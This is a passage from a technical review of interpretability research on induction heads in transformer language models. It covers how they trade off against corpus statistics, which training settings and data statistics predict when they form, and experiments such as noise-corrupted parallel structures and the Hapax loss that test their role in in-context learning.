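A feed-forward layer can store the corpus bigrams in the same way, weighting each by the logarithm of its probability. Bietti and colleagues tested the trained matrices for these pairs and found most of them, although the output matrix and the feed-forward layer departed from this scheme late in training. The table of counts that an n-gram rule uses is therefore an identifiable component of this small network.

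### When the corpus and the context disagree

Suppose "q" is almost always followed by "u" in the corpus, but the only earlier "q" in this sequence came before "z". An n-gram rule predicts "u", an induction head promotes "z", and the network adds the two contributions. If "u" follows "q" with probability 0.95 in the corpus and "z" with probability 0.001, the head has to raise the score of "z" by about 6.9 nats before "z" becomes more likely than "u".

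An ideal predictor would compute how likely "q" is to be a trigger in this sequence. Suppose 5% of characters are triggers and a trigger's successor is equally likely to be any of the 65 characters. By Bayes' rule, a single "qz" raises the probability that "q" is a trigger from 5% to 45%, because "qz" is otherwise rare. A second "qz" raises it to 99.9%. But if "t" is followed by "h", which happens 30% of the time anyway, the probability that "t" is a trigger falls to 0.3%, and the prediction hardly changes. The ideal predictor should therefore follow the context mainly when it is surprising.

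Bietti and colleagues found that when triggers varied between sequences, the trained networks often followed the induction head, but tended to follow the corpus if the recalled character was already among the top corpus predictions. They don't offer the Bayesian explanation, but it fits what they observed.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, traced the two sides of such a conflict to different layers. In their version of the task, a trigger precedes a token specific to that sequence half the time and a generic token, the same in every sequence, the other half. A correct predictor would give each a probability of 0.5, and the trained two-layer network gave the generic token about 0.5. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the sequence-specific token rose to about 0.98. The attention head had learned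 to ignore earlier places where the generic token followed the trigger.

The network learned the generic token first. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which, after one training step, the feed-forward layer's preference for the generic token is proportional to how often that token follows the trigger. At the same learning rate, attention's preference is smaller by a factor equal to the number of ordinary tokens (65 here), so it is easily lost in noise.

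They saw a similar order in Pythia-1B. Given a sentence in which John gives something to someone and Mary is the only other person mentioned, the model predicted "the" after "to" from about step 10 of training and began to prefer "Mary" only after step 2,000. Keeping only the strongest components of some feed-forward matrices raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. After "Madrid is located in", a similar change cut the probability of "the" from 50% to 3% and raised that of "Spain" from 8% to 30%.

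In the Madrid example, "Spain" isn't in the prompt, so it must have come from the model's weights. The example therefore doesn't show context overriding what the model learned from the corpus. Chen and colleagues use "in-context reasoning" for any prediction that depends on more than the last token, which is broader than in-context learning. Their results on Pythia show that some feed-forward matrices favour generic words, but not that those matrices store all corpus knowledge.

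### False statements about capitals

Prompts that contradict known facts create a more direct conflict between context and memory in language models. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. They gave Pythia-1.4B 62,992 such prompts, pairing every country with the capitals of others. The model answered from memory more often for countries that were common in its training data. It repeated the false capital less often when either the country or the false capital was common. One would expect this if training strengthens the associations it repeats most.

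In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of them, but almost none in Qwen3-32B. Models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly. Alternatively, the researchers' estimates of word frequency, which came from a general word list, may not match Qwen's training data.

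Larger models relied on memory more, although for other kinds of facts, part of this trend arises because small models never learned the facts. Rewording the question could change how often a model answered from memory by 80 percentage points or more. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered this share in some other model families.

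An n-gram rule can't easily explain why irrelevant text matters so much, and an induction head alone doesn't explain it either. Earlier work tried to identify separate heads for memory and for context. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite a later finding that these heads can swap roles when the conflict between memory and context changes slightly, so neither role may belong to a fixed set of heads.

### Recalling a list in order

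Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested recall without a competing fact. They showed models 500 common English words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. They averaged over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out the effects of the words' meanings. To test the role of induction heads, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from outside the top 300.

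| Model | One induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.3% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Removing induction heads lowered the probability of the correct next word in most models, while removing random heads often raised it. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally work against this kind of recall. The main exception is the Gemma model without instruction tuning, where removing random heads lowered the probability almost as much as removing induction heads. Llama barely favored the next word even before any heads were removed. Mistral without instruction tuning favored repeating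 the current word.

All these probabilities are low. Choosing at random among the 500 words would give each one a probability of 0.2%. A single repeated word is weak evidence that the list is starting again, so even a model that can copy well would probably do little copying here.

In a second test, the prompt made the task clear with examples of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy. The instruction-tuned Llama model then followed a letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 28%, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 90%. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 97% with all its heads, 0% without 50 induction heads and 100% without 50 random heads, but removing 100 random heads also reduced its score to zero. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn the task reliably.

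The contrast at 50 heads is strong evidence that these two models use induction heads to copy lists. Exactly which heads do the copying is less clear, because most heads within a model had similar induction scores. The result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, because their tasks often required an answer that wasn't in the prompt, whereas every answer here could be copied from it.

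## Predicting when induction heads form from repeated word pairs

Language models form induction heads at very different points in training. The heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models of Olsson and colleagues, but after as few as 64 million in other models. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trace most of this spread to two settings that researchers choose before training. They also test how often word pairs must repeat in the training text for the heads to form at all.

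### A formula for the starting point

The two settings are the batch size $B$, the number of sequences a model reads before each weight update, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, once for each of 18 combinations of these settings. They plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and took the first sharp bend in the curve as the point where induction heads start to form.

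Three of the 18 models never formed any. To the other 15, the researchers added 14 runs of models with 125 or 350 million parameters and six existing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. The number of updates before induction heads appeared in these 35 models roughly followed

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205. The heads should therefore start to form after about 2,800 updates, or about 46 million tokens at 16,384 tokens per update.

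Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 35%, but each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by 30%. Doubling the batch size cuts updates by 23% and raises total tokens by 55%.

Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this is slightly inflated because both counts include the factor $B \times C$. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the formula to 28 of the models and used it to predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained 77–93% of the variance.

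Adding model size to the formula made no measurable difference. The evidence is thinner for models above 350 million parameters, though. All six Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes, so the formula has passed a test at only one setting in that range.

Repeated runs of the 50-million-parameter model show where the formula is less accurate. The last column averages three runs with different random seeds:

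| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The benefit of larger settings levels off. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only 11%, compared with the 35% the formula predicts.

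The predicted number of updates also depends on which sign of an induction head one measures. If one instead uses the point where the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs begins to rise, the corresponding formula gives about 9,200 updates for 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The attention pattern forms first, and the copied token becomes the model's top prediction much later.

### Frequency and reliability

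The three models without induction heads had contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. More than 95% of passages this short contain no repeated word pair, so copying would rarely help. To separate repetition from context size, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected passages of web text so that a chosen share of them contained a repeated pair. A larger share led to stronger heads but didn't clearly change when they started to form. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no heads formed.

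A passage can contain many repeated words but few repeated pairs, so the researchers define two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. For example:

moth lamp fern cup oak pin moth lamp oak pin

The last four of these ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. The second "moth" is again followed by "lamp", and the second "oak" by "pin". The second "lamp" has a new successor, and the last "pin" has none. Two of the four repeated tokens therefore have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

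Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of web pages and set the frequency and reliability of the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 when reliability was 0.3 or higher, but never formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when frequency was 0.9.

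They then fitted a smooth curve to the models' best prefix-matching scores. The boundary, where the fitted score is 0.5, is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, this requires a reliability of about 0.37, which is slightly too strict, since heads already formed at 0.3. At a frequency of 0.01, it requires 0.89. A reliability of 0.1 would need a frequency above 1, which is impossible, so heads should not form at that reliability, and this agrees with the grid.

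Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination led to induction heads. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose "lamp" would otherwise have a probability of 0.01 after "moth". Raising that probability to match the reliability lowers the average loss at each later "moth" by 3.8 nats if the reliability is 0.9, but by only 0.14 if it is 0.1. Multiplying by the frequencies gives 0.38 and 0.13 nats per token, so copying lowers the loss about three times as much in the first case.

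The boundary doesn't directly apply to real text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads, after about 20,000 updates. One likely reason is that the artificial text repeats every word's successor at the same rate, while real text probably concentrates its repetition in names and technical terms, where copying is much more reliable than average. The researchers leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible imitation of language.

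### Repetition alone isn't enough

In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the web statistics with nine artificial tables of transition probabilities. The tables varied in whether the next word depended on the current one, whether words fell into categories whose members had similar successors, and whether word frequencies were uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian.

Induction heads did not form with any table when frequency and reliability were both 0.1. When both were 0.9, heads formed with every table in which the next word depended on the current one, and with no others. Categories and word frequencies mattered only near the boundary between heads forming and not forming. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the table combined categories, a Zipfian distribution of word frequencies and dependence between neighbouring words.

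So repetition was necessary but not sufficient for induction heads to form, at least as measured by prefix matching. But in some of the highly repetitive texts without dependence between neighbouring words, heads promoted the right token and the models completed repeated pairs, even though prefix-matching scores stayed low. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain this discrepancy, but suggest that these models may copy by another mechanism. Forcing pairs to repeat also creates some dependence between words, even in texts the table lists as having none.

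### Why longer contexts can speed up or slow down learning

In experiments on associative recall, longer contexts delay induction heads instead of hastening them. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, gave small two-layer transformers a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and measured how long they trained before reaching 5% accuracy:

$$\text{time} \propto N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

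Doubling the vocabulary makes learning take about 1.7 times as long, while doubling the number of pairs makes it take about 4.8 times as long.

Zucchet and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model in which only one of $T$ tokens matters for the answer. Attention starts out spread evenly, so the relevant token gets only $1/T$ of it. As in the network of Bietti and colleagues, the output weights have to learn first, and they have to do so from this weak signal. For inputs with $d$ entries, the time before the loss starts to fall is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$. An induction head needs two attention layers to focus at once, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest this is why the exponent on the number of pairs is above 2.

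In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) find that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples the time. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that labels an item using a list of item-label pairs. Under idealised conditions, including weights that all start at zero, they prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In experiments, only three of these mattered, one each for attending to the previous item, matching and copying, which together make up an induction head. When they allowed only these three to change, the head formed slightly sooner than it did without the restriction. Their result about context length comes from this reduced model.

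A longer context has different effects in the recall tasks and in ordinary language modelling, which resolves the conflict with Aoyama and colleagues. In the recall tasks, each sequence has one scored prediction and one useful match, so adding pairs only adds distractors. In ordinary language modelling, every token is a prediction to learn from, and longer passages contain many more repeated pairs. Going from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the frequency in the web text from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14. A passage 16 times as long then contains about 65 repeated pairs instead of fewer than one.

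Markov chains are an intermediate case under this explanation. Gibson and colleagues also trained on one prediction per sequence, but longer Markov sequences contain more matches. They derived a delay that grows as $N/\log N$ with the sequence length $N$, far more slowly than in the recall tasks.

In language models too, harder retrieval may eventually outweigh the benefits of longer contexts. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of later formation at their longest contexts, but they don't know whether this is systematic or what causes it. If the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, their formula describes only contexts shorter than the point where this happens. Induction heads form only slightly earlier with contexts of 2,048 tokens than with 1,024, which would be consistent with this.

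Zucchet and colleagues also found that repeating the queried key within a context sped up learning by a factor of up to four, even when the test sequences had no repeats. In their simplified model, a relevant token that appears $B$ times starts with a share of $B/T$ of the attention, which shortens the wait by a factor of about $B$. This could explain why burstiness favoured in-context learning in the image-label tasks. Querying two particular keys more often across the whole training set sped up learning by a factor of up to two. Too much repetition of either kind led to solutions that failed on ordinary sequences. For example, if the queried key appears several times, a model can choose the most frequent value.

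Repetition across the training set also helps a model to memorise. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* covers both this in-weights learning and in-context learning in one theory of attention-only transformers. As in the work of Muşat and colleagues, a few coordinates describe how the weights change, but the theory applies to a wider range of tasks. Some coordinates match a token with an earlier copy of itself, as an induction head does, while others match it with a partner stored in the weights. The theory can therefore be used to derive how the data affect the competition between the two kinds of learning. The random starting weights can also determine which of several in-context circuits comes to dominate. The proof covers only networks whose starting weights can be described by these coordinates. Ordinary networks have been observed to approach this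 form during training, but this has not yet been proved.

### Reweighting the tokens that use the circuit

Aoyama and colleagues changed the text. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, left the text unchanged and instead changed how much a two-layer attention-only transformer of 3 million parameters learned from each token. They chose the tokens using a measure called susceptibility.

A susceptibility describes how one part of a network would respond to a small change in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate it from a trained network by freezing everything except one attention head and nudging that head's weights at random, with a preference for nudges that keep the loss low. For each nudge, they record the average loss on ordinary text and the loss on one particular token. The susceptibility is then

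$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\left(\text{rise in average loss},\ \text{loss on the token} - \text{average loss}\right)$$

Suppose three nudges raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the difference between the token's loss and the average by 0, 0.5 and 1. The covariance is 0.033, so the susceptibility is −0.033. The nudges that raise the average loss most also make this token much less likely, which suggests that the head normally helps to predict it. A susceptibility that is positive relative to those of other tokens suggests that the head normally makes the token less likely.

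The model has 16 heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues looked for the main patterns of variation among them. The second-strongest pattern has word endings at one end and, at the other, repeated pairs that are uncommon in the text as a whole. In a passage about an enzyme, rare biological terms scored most strongly at the repeated-pair end, but only from their second appearance onwards.

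Wang and Murfet then trained models from scratch on the same text, multiplying the loss on tokens with strong scores at the repeated-pair end by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models for each weight. With a weight of 0, the model still receives the repeated words as input, but its predictions of them don't affect training.

Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at a weight of 0. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than normal and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads responded similarly, as expected if the two kinds of head develop together.

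This is good evidence that the reward for predicting these tokens causes the circuit to form, because the models saw the same text each time. But the tokens were chosen by their position on a pattern that contrasts repeated pairs with word endings, so repetition may not be the only property involved. The method also needs a trained network that already contains the circuit, whereas Aoyama and colleagues' formula needs only the training settings.

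### Tracing the heads to training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which passages in a real training set lead induction heads to form. They used an influence function, which estimates how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more. Here the result is how strongly one induction head promotes the right token in repeated random sequences. An example scores highly if training on it would change the head's weights in a way that improves this copying.

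The researchers scored every example in the stretch of training where induction heads form, about a million for the smallest model. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, either ignoring the highest-scoring examples (at most about 10% of the data) or showing them twice. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random examples had almost no effect.

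Many of the highest-scoring examples came from XML files, LaTeX documents and program code, and some were meaningless repeated strings such as "Aczg". Examples that scored highly for one induction head usually scored highly for the others. Such examples occurred throughout the period studied, and those from earlier or later stages could replace the ones from when the heads formed. Even when the model trained on only a random 5% of examples during this period, its induction score rose. The heads eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the highest-scoring examples. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads develop as evidence steadily accumulates and that repetitive examples make them form sooner.

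Very small models may form induction heads more slowly, which would limit the claim that size doesn't matter. All four of these models had the same batch and context sizes, but the heads finished forming around step 2,000 in the model with 14 million parameters and around step 800 in the one with 160 million. This doesn't refute the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, because they measured the start of the rise and used no model below 50 million parameters.

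Chen and colleagues also tested whether repetition alone explains their results. Without using the influence scores, they built a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as their selected examples, and with similar entropy and subject areas. Adding this set helped less than adding the selected examples, so the scores reflect more than the presence of repeated sequences. The additional factor could still be a statistical property of the text, such as reliability, which Chen and colleagues don't mention matching and which mattered a lot in the grid of 60 models.

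The researchers then had a language model extract about 900 templates from the most influential examples and write programs to generate new text from the templates. Adding this artificial text raised induction scores at the end of the formation period by 10–16% in all four models. The largest model improved more with templates from the smallest model than with its own.

These retraining experiments, the grid and the reweighting are strong evidence that the statistics of the training text cause induction heads to form. Changing the text, or how much the model learns from parts of it, changed when the heads appeared and sometimes whether they did. But the largest model in these experiments had 160 million parameters. For OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues computed influence scores but did not retrain the models. The highest-scoring examples there were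 often lists, tables and reused phrases, which suggests that larger models also learn from repeated structures whose exact words differ.

The same changes to the data affected in-context learning, measured by how much the loss falls along a text. Ignoring the influential examples made the loss fall less over the first 500 tokens of Wikipedia passages, and duplicating them made it fall more. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that hidden factors are possible. Repetitive text might also train other parts of the network to use the context, so the heads and the loss could change together even if the heads contributed little.

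## Removing patterns from the training text

Induction heads form because word pairs recur in the training text, but copying a pair isn't enough to complete the capitals prompt. Two groups of researchers tested which patterns in ordinary text help a model learn from worked examples. One group corrupted particular patterns in the training text, the other stopped rewarding the model for predicting them, and both then measured few-shot accuracy.

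### Phrases that share a template

Ordinary text contains few lists of worked examples, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that it contains many phrases that resemble each other. In one passage about newborns, the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015" is a kind of worked example for "Infant mortality in 2013" in the next sentence.

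A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same context window that come from the same distribution. Exact repeats are a special case. Other pairs share only their grammar, like "We will estimate" and "it can be", or require knowledge, like the name of a basketball player followed by the player's position.

To detect these pairs, Chen and colleagues reason that if two phrases are examples of the same task, training on one should make the other easier to predict. They split the earlier phrase into its last token $x_f$ and the context before it, $c_f$, and do the same for the later phrase, $x_l$ and $c_l$. They take one training step on the earlier phrase, which changes the model's weights from $w$ to $w'$, and measure the effect on the later one:

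$$w' = w + \eta\,\nabla_w \log p(x_f\mid c_f;\,w)$$

$$\alpha = \log p(x_l\mid c_l;\,w') - \log p(x_l\mid c_l;\,w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the step raises the probability of "2013" after "Infant mortality in" from 0.020 to 0.022, the strength $\alpha$ is 0.095. An unrelated earlier phrase should give a strength near zero.

Scoring every pair of phrases would take too long, so the researchers trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) on 128 earlier phrases at a time. This identifies the exact token that ends the later phrase, but only the rough location of the earlier one. The group scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores from training on each earlier phrase separately. The two phrases in a detected pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

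### Few-shot accuracy after adding noise

Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the highest-scoring pairs with a random token. They then continued training four existing GPT-2 models on the altered web text, with 5% to 20% noise. For comparison, they trained other copies on clean text and on text with the same amount of noise in random places.

They tested the models on nine simple tasks, using prompts with 64 to 128 examples. Four tasks involved language, such as changing a verb's tense, and five involved patterns of arbitrary words, such as copying the input. Chen and colleagues report few-shot accuracy in percentage points above guessing:

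| Parameters | Clean text | Random noise | Noise in parallel structures | Noise in parallel structures, except repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 22.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 28.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 31.8 |

Averaged over the four models, noise in parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51%, compared with about 2% for random noise. Random noise affected the models differently, lowering the smallest model's accuracy by 23% but raising that of the two largest. The average fall is still 52% when the random-noise models are the baseline, so the main result doesn't depend on these differences.

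To check whether the noise had damaged the models' knowledge of words instead of their ability to use a prompt, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. Models trained with the two kinds of noise then differed by at most half a percentage point, so most of the damage was to in-context learning.

The last column of the table shows the results of a test of whether parallel structures matter only because they include repetition. The researchers left out pairs that end in the same two tokens. Accuracy still fell by 38% on average, so phrases that are similar but not identical matter too. But the drop shrank from 67% in the smallest model to 18% in the largest, and the largest model changed verb forms as well as it did after training on clean text. These results are hard to extrapolate to today's far larger models.

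Chen and colleagues conclude that parallel structures have a larger effect than repetition. Their evidence is indirect, because they never added noise to the repeats alone. When they left the repeats intact and added noise only to the other parallel structures, accuracy on the copying task still fell by 82% on average. They suggest that models generalise between different kinds of parallel structure.

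### What the noise and the detector leave unclear

Noise can remove useful examples and also train the model not to rely on the pattern. Suppose that, without noise, a passage containing "moth lamp" has "lamp" after the second "moth" 90% of the time. If targeted noise replaces that second "lamp" in 80% of these cases, the correct probability for "lamp" drops to 18%. Random noise on 20% of all tokens would leave it at 72%. A model trained on the targeted noise should learn to give much less weight to the earlier "moth lamp".

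Training models from scratch was too expensive, so Chen and colleagues chose this method to make existing models unlearn what they had learned. Their results are therefore good evidence that further training can remove in-context learning, but weaker evidence about how it first develops.

The detector also makes the results harder to interpret. It selects tokens that GPT-2 Small predicts better after training on earlier text, and the researchers then test whether such tokens matter for learning from earlier text in GPT-2 models, which is somewhat circular. A high score doesn't prove that two phrases share a template either, because a training step on a passage about infant mortality could raise the probability of other medical words.

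Another control partly addresses the problem of shared topics. The researchers added noise to tokens that become easier to predict when all the earlier text is available but aren't part of detected parallel structures. This lowered accuracy by 17.5% on average, and by only about 3% in the two largest models. Useful distant context is therefore not enough to explain the main result. The control doesn't show which property of the detected phrases is responsible, and a larger detector might pick out different phrases.

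### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models from scratch and left the text intact. They wanted to know whether models can learn abstractive tasks, whose answers aren't in the prompt, without first becoming good at copying. The capitals prompt is an abstractive task. In an extractive task, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

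Suppressing induction heads directly did not work. When the researchers penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. When they repeatedly reset the heads with high prefix-matching scores in a smaller model, that model ended up with three times as many induction heads as normal. They therefore changed what the model gains from copying.

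Their method, Hapax, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context window. Consider this sequence again:

moth lamp fern cup oak pin moth lamp oak pin

The second "lamp" and the last "pin" don't count towards the loss, because "moth lamp" and "oak pin" have occurred before. The second "moth" and the second "oak" do count, because the pairs "pin moth" and "lamp oak" are new. The model still reads all ten tokens.

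This rule excludes 31.7% of tokens in the Pile, far more than the 6.4% that Arora and colleagues counted as recalled. One reason is that Hapax also excludes repeats of common pairs such as "of the", which a model could predict without copying.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. To test copying, they gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and had them predict the last. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The Hapax model also did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly. For example, its accuracy at picking the first of three words was 19%, against 95% for the ordinary model.

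Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain why the Hapax model copies poorly. A third model was trained without the loss on the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied random sequences 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

### Which tasks survive

The researchers tested 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the Hapax model. The two models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and the Hapax model did better on 13 of them.

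Both models generally did better with five examples than with one, so they were using the prompt and not just recalling facts. The Hapax model could still learn which capital belongs to which country, because the first "Cairo" after "Egypt" in a window usually counts towards the loss. Like Wibisono and Wang's bag-of-words model, it can learn such facts from words that occur together, without any copying.

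Some tasks reuse a few labels, so the correct answer often appears among the examples. With four equally common labels, for instance, at least one of five random examples has the right label 76% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated every test with examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The Hapax model then did significantly better on 26 of 28 tasks. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent:

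| Task | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| News topic | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Musician to instrument | 23.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
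| Average of all 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Şahin and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model gets part of its usual accuracy by copying labels from the examples. The conclusion is convincing for sentiment, where the model's accuracy collapses when the right label is missing. Liu found a similar result when all the examples had the same label.

But keeping the answer out also favors any model that avoids repeating words from the prompt. Hapax encourages this avoidance. When a token recurs, the loss counts the token after it only if that pair hasn't already appeared in the window, so copying what followed the token earlier is always wrong at the positions that count. As training went on, the Hapax model got worse at continuing repeated passages of natural text.

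The sentiment results suggest that this habit matters. The only labels are "positive" and "negative", so when the answer is kept out of the examples, all five have the opposite label. A Hapax model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 86.7% with these misleading examples, compared with 28.8% with ordinary ones. A model that had only learned to classify reviews should not do so much better with misleading examples. The 26 out of 28 result therefore probably overstates how much better the Hapax model learns from examples.

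Tasks such as changing verb tense are better evidence, because keeping the answer out of the prompt hardly affects them. The Hapax model produced the right past tense 78% of the time, which it couldn't do just by avoiding the words in the prompt. Its lead over the ordinary model may still come partly from making fewer copying errors, since the ordinary model often started repeating itself when both models continued pieces of web text.

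The results at 2.8 billion parameters are similar. The larger Hapax model averaged 25.2% under the standard test, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. However, both sizes are small by current standards, and accuracy on many of the tasks was low. On Polish-to-English translation, neither of the billion-parameter models got more than about 2% right.

### A stricter version

Similar tokens, such as the separate tokens for "National" with and without a space before it, can also encourage copying. Şahin and colleagues trained another billion-parameter model, this time also ignoring the loss when both tokens of a pair were similar to those of an earlier pair. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the tokens' input vectors, with a threshold of 0.3. This rule excluded 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on random copying by 89%.

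The stricter model's average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, about half that of the ordinary model. It did better on only seven of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, but on 16 of 26 when the answer was kept out. Its accuracy dropped to zero on sentiment and to 38.9% on past tenses. But it named capitals correctly almost as often as the ordinary model and translated better on average, at 7.9% compared with 4.3%.

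It is hard to tell why the other tasks suffered. The broad similarity rule removes some useful training signal that has little to do with copying, and there was no control model that ignored 52.5% of tokens at random. The rule may also exclude parallel structures that aren't exact repeats, such as "in 2013" after "in 2015" if the tokens for the years are similar enough. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that removing such structures would harm few-shot learning.

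### The induction heads that remain

The experiment comes close to directly testing Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the Hapax model, only one did, and it developed gradually. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for abstractive tasks.

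The timing also fits a weaker link between the two abilities. With the answer kept out, the ordinary and Hapax models learned to do abstractive tasks at about the same point in training. In two further pairs of models with different random seeds, both kinds stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. The ordinary models had suddenly improved at copying well before this, but they did not start improving on abstractive tasks noticeably earlier than the Hapax models.

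So a model can learn abstractive tasks without strong copying or a sudden burst of induction heads. This doesn't show that copying and abstractive learning are fully independent, because the Hapax model kept one strong prefix-matching head and some ability to copy. Its copying accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's after 5,000 steps but only 66% below at the end of training. Weak induction heads could have helped function-vector heads develop.

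But many of the remaining heads no longer copy. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

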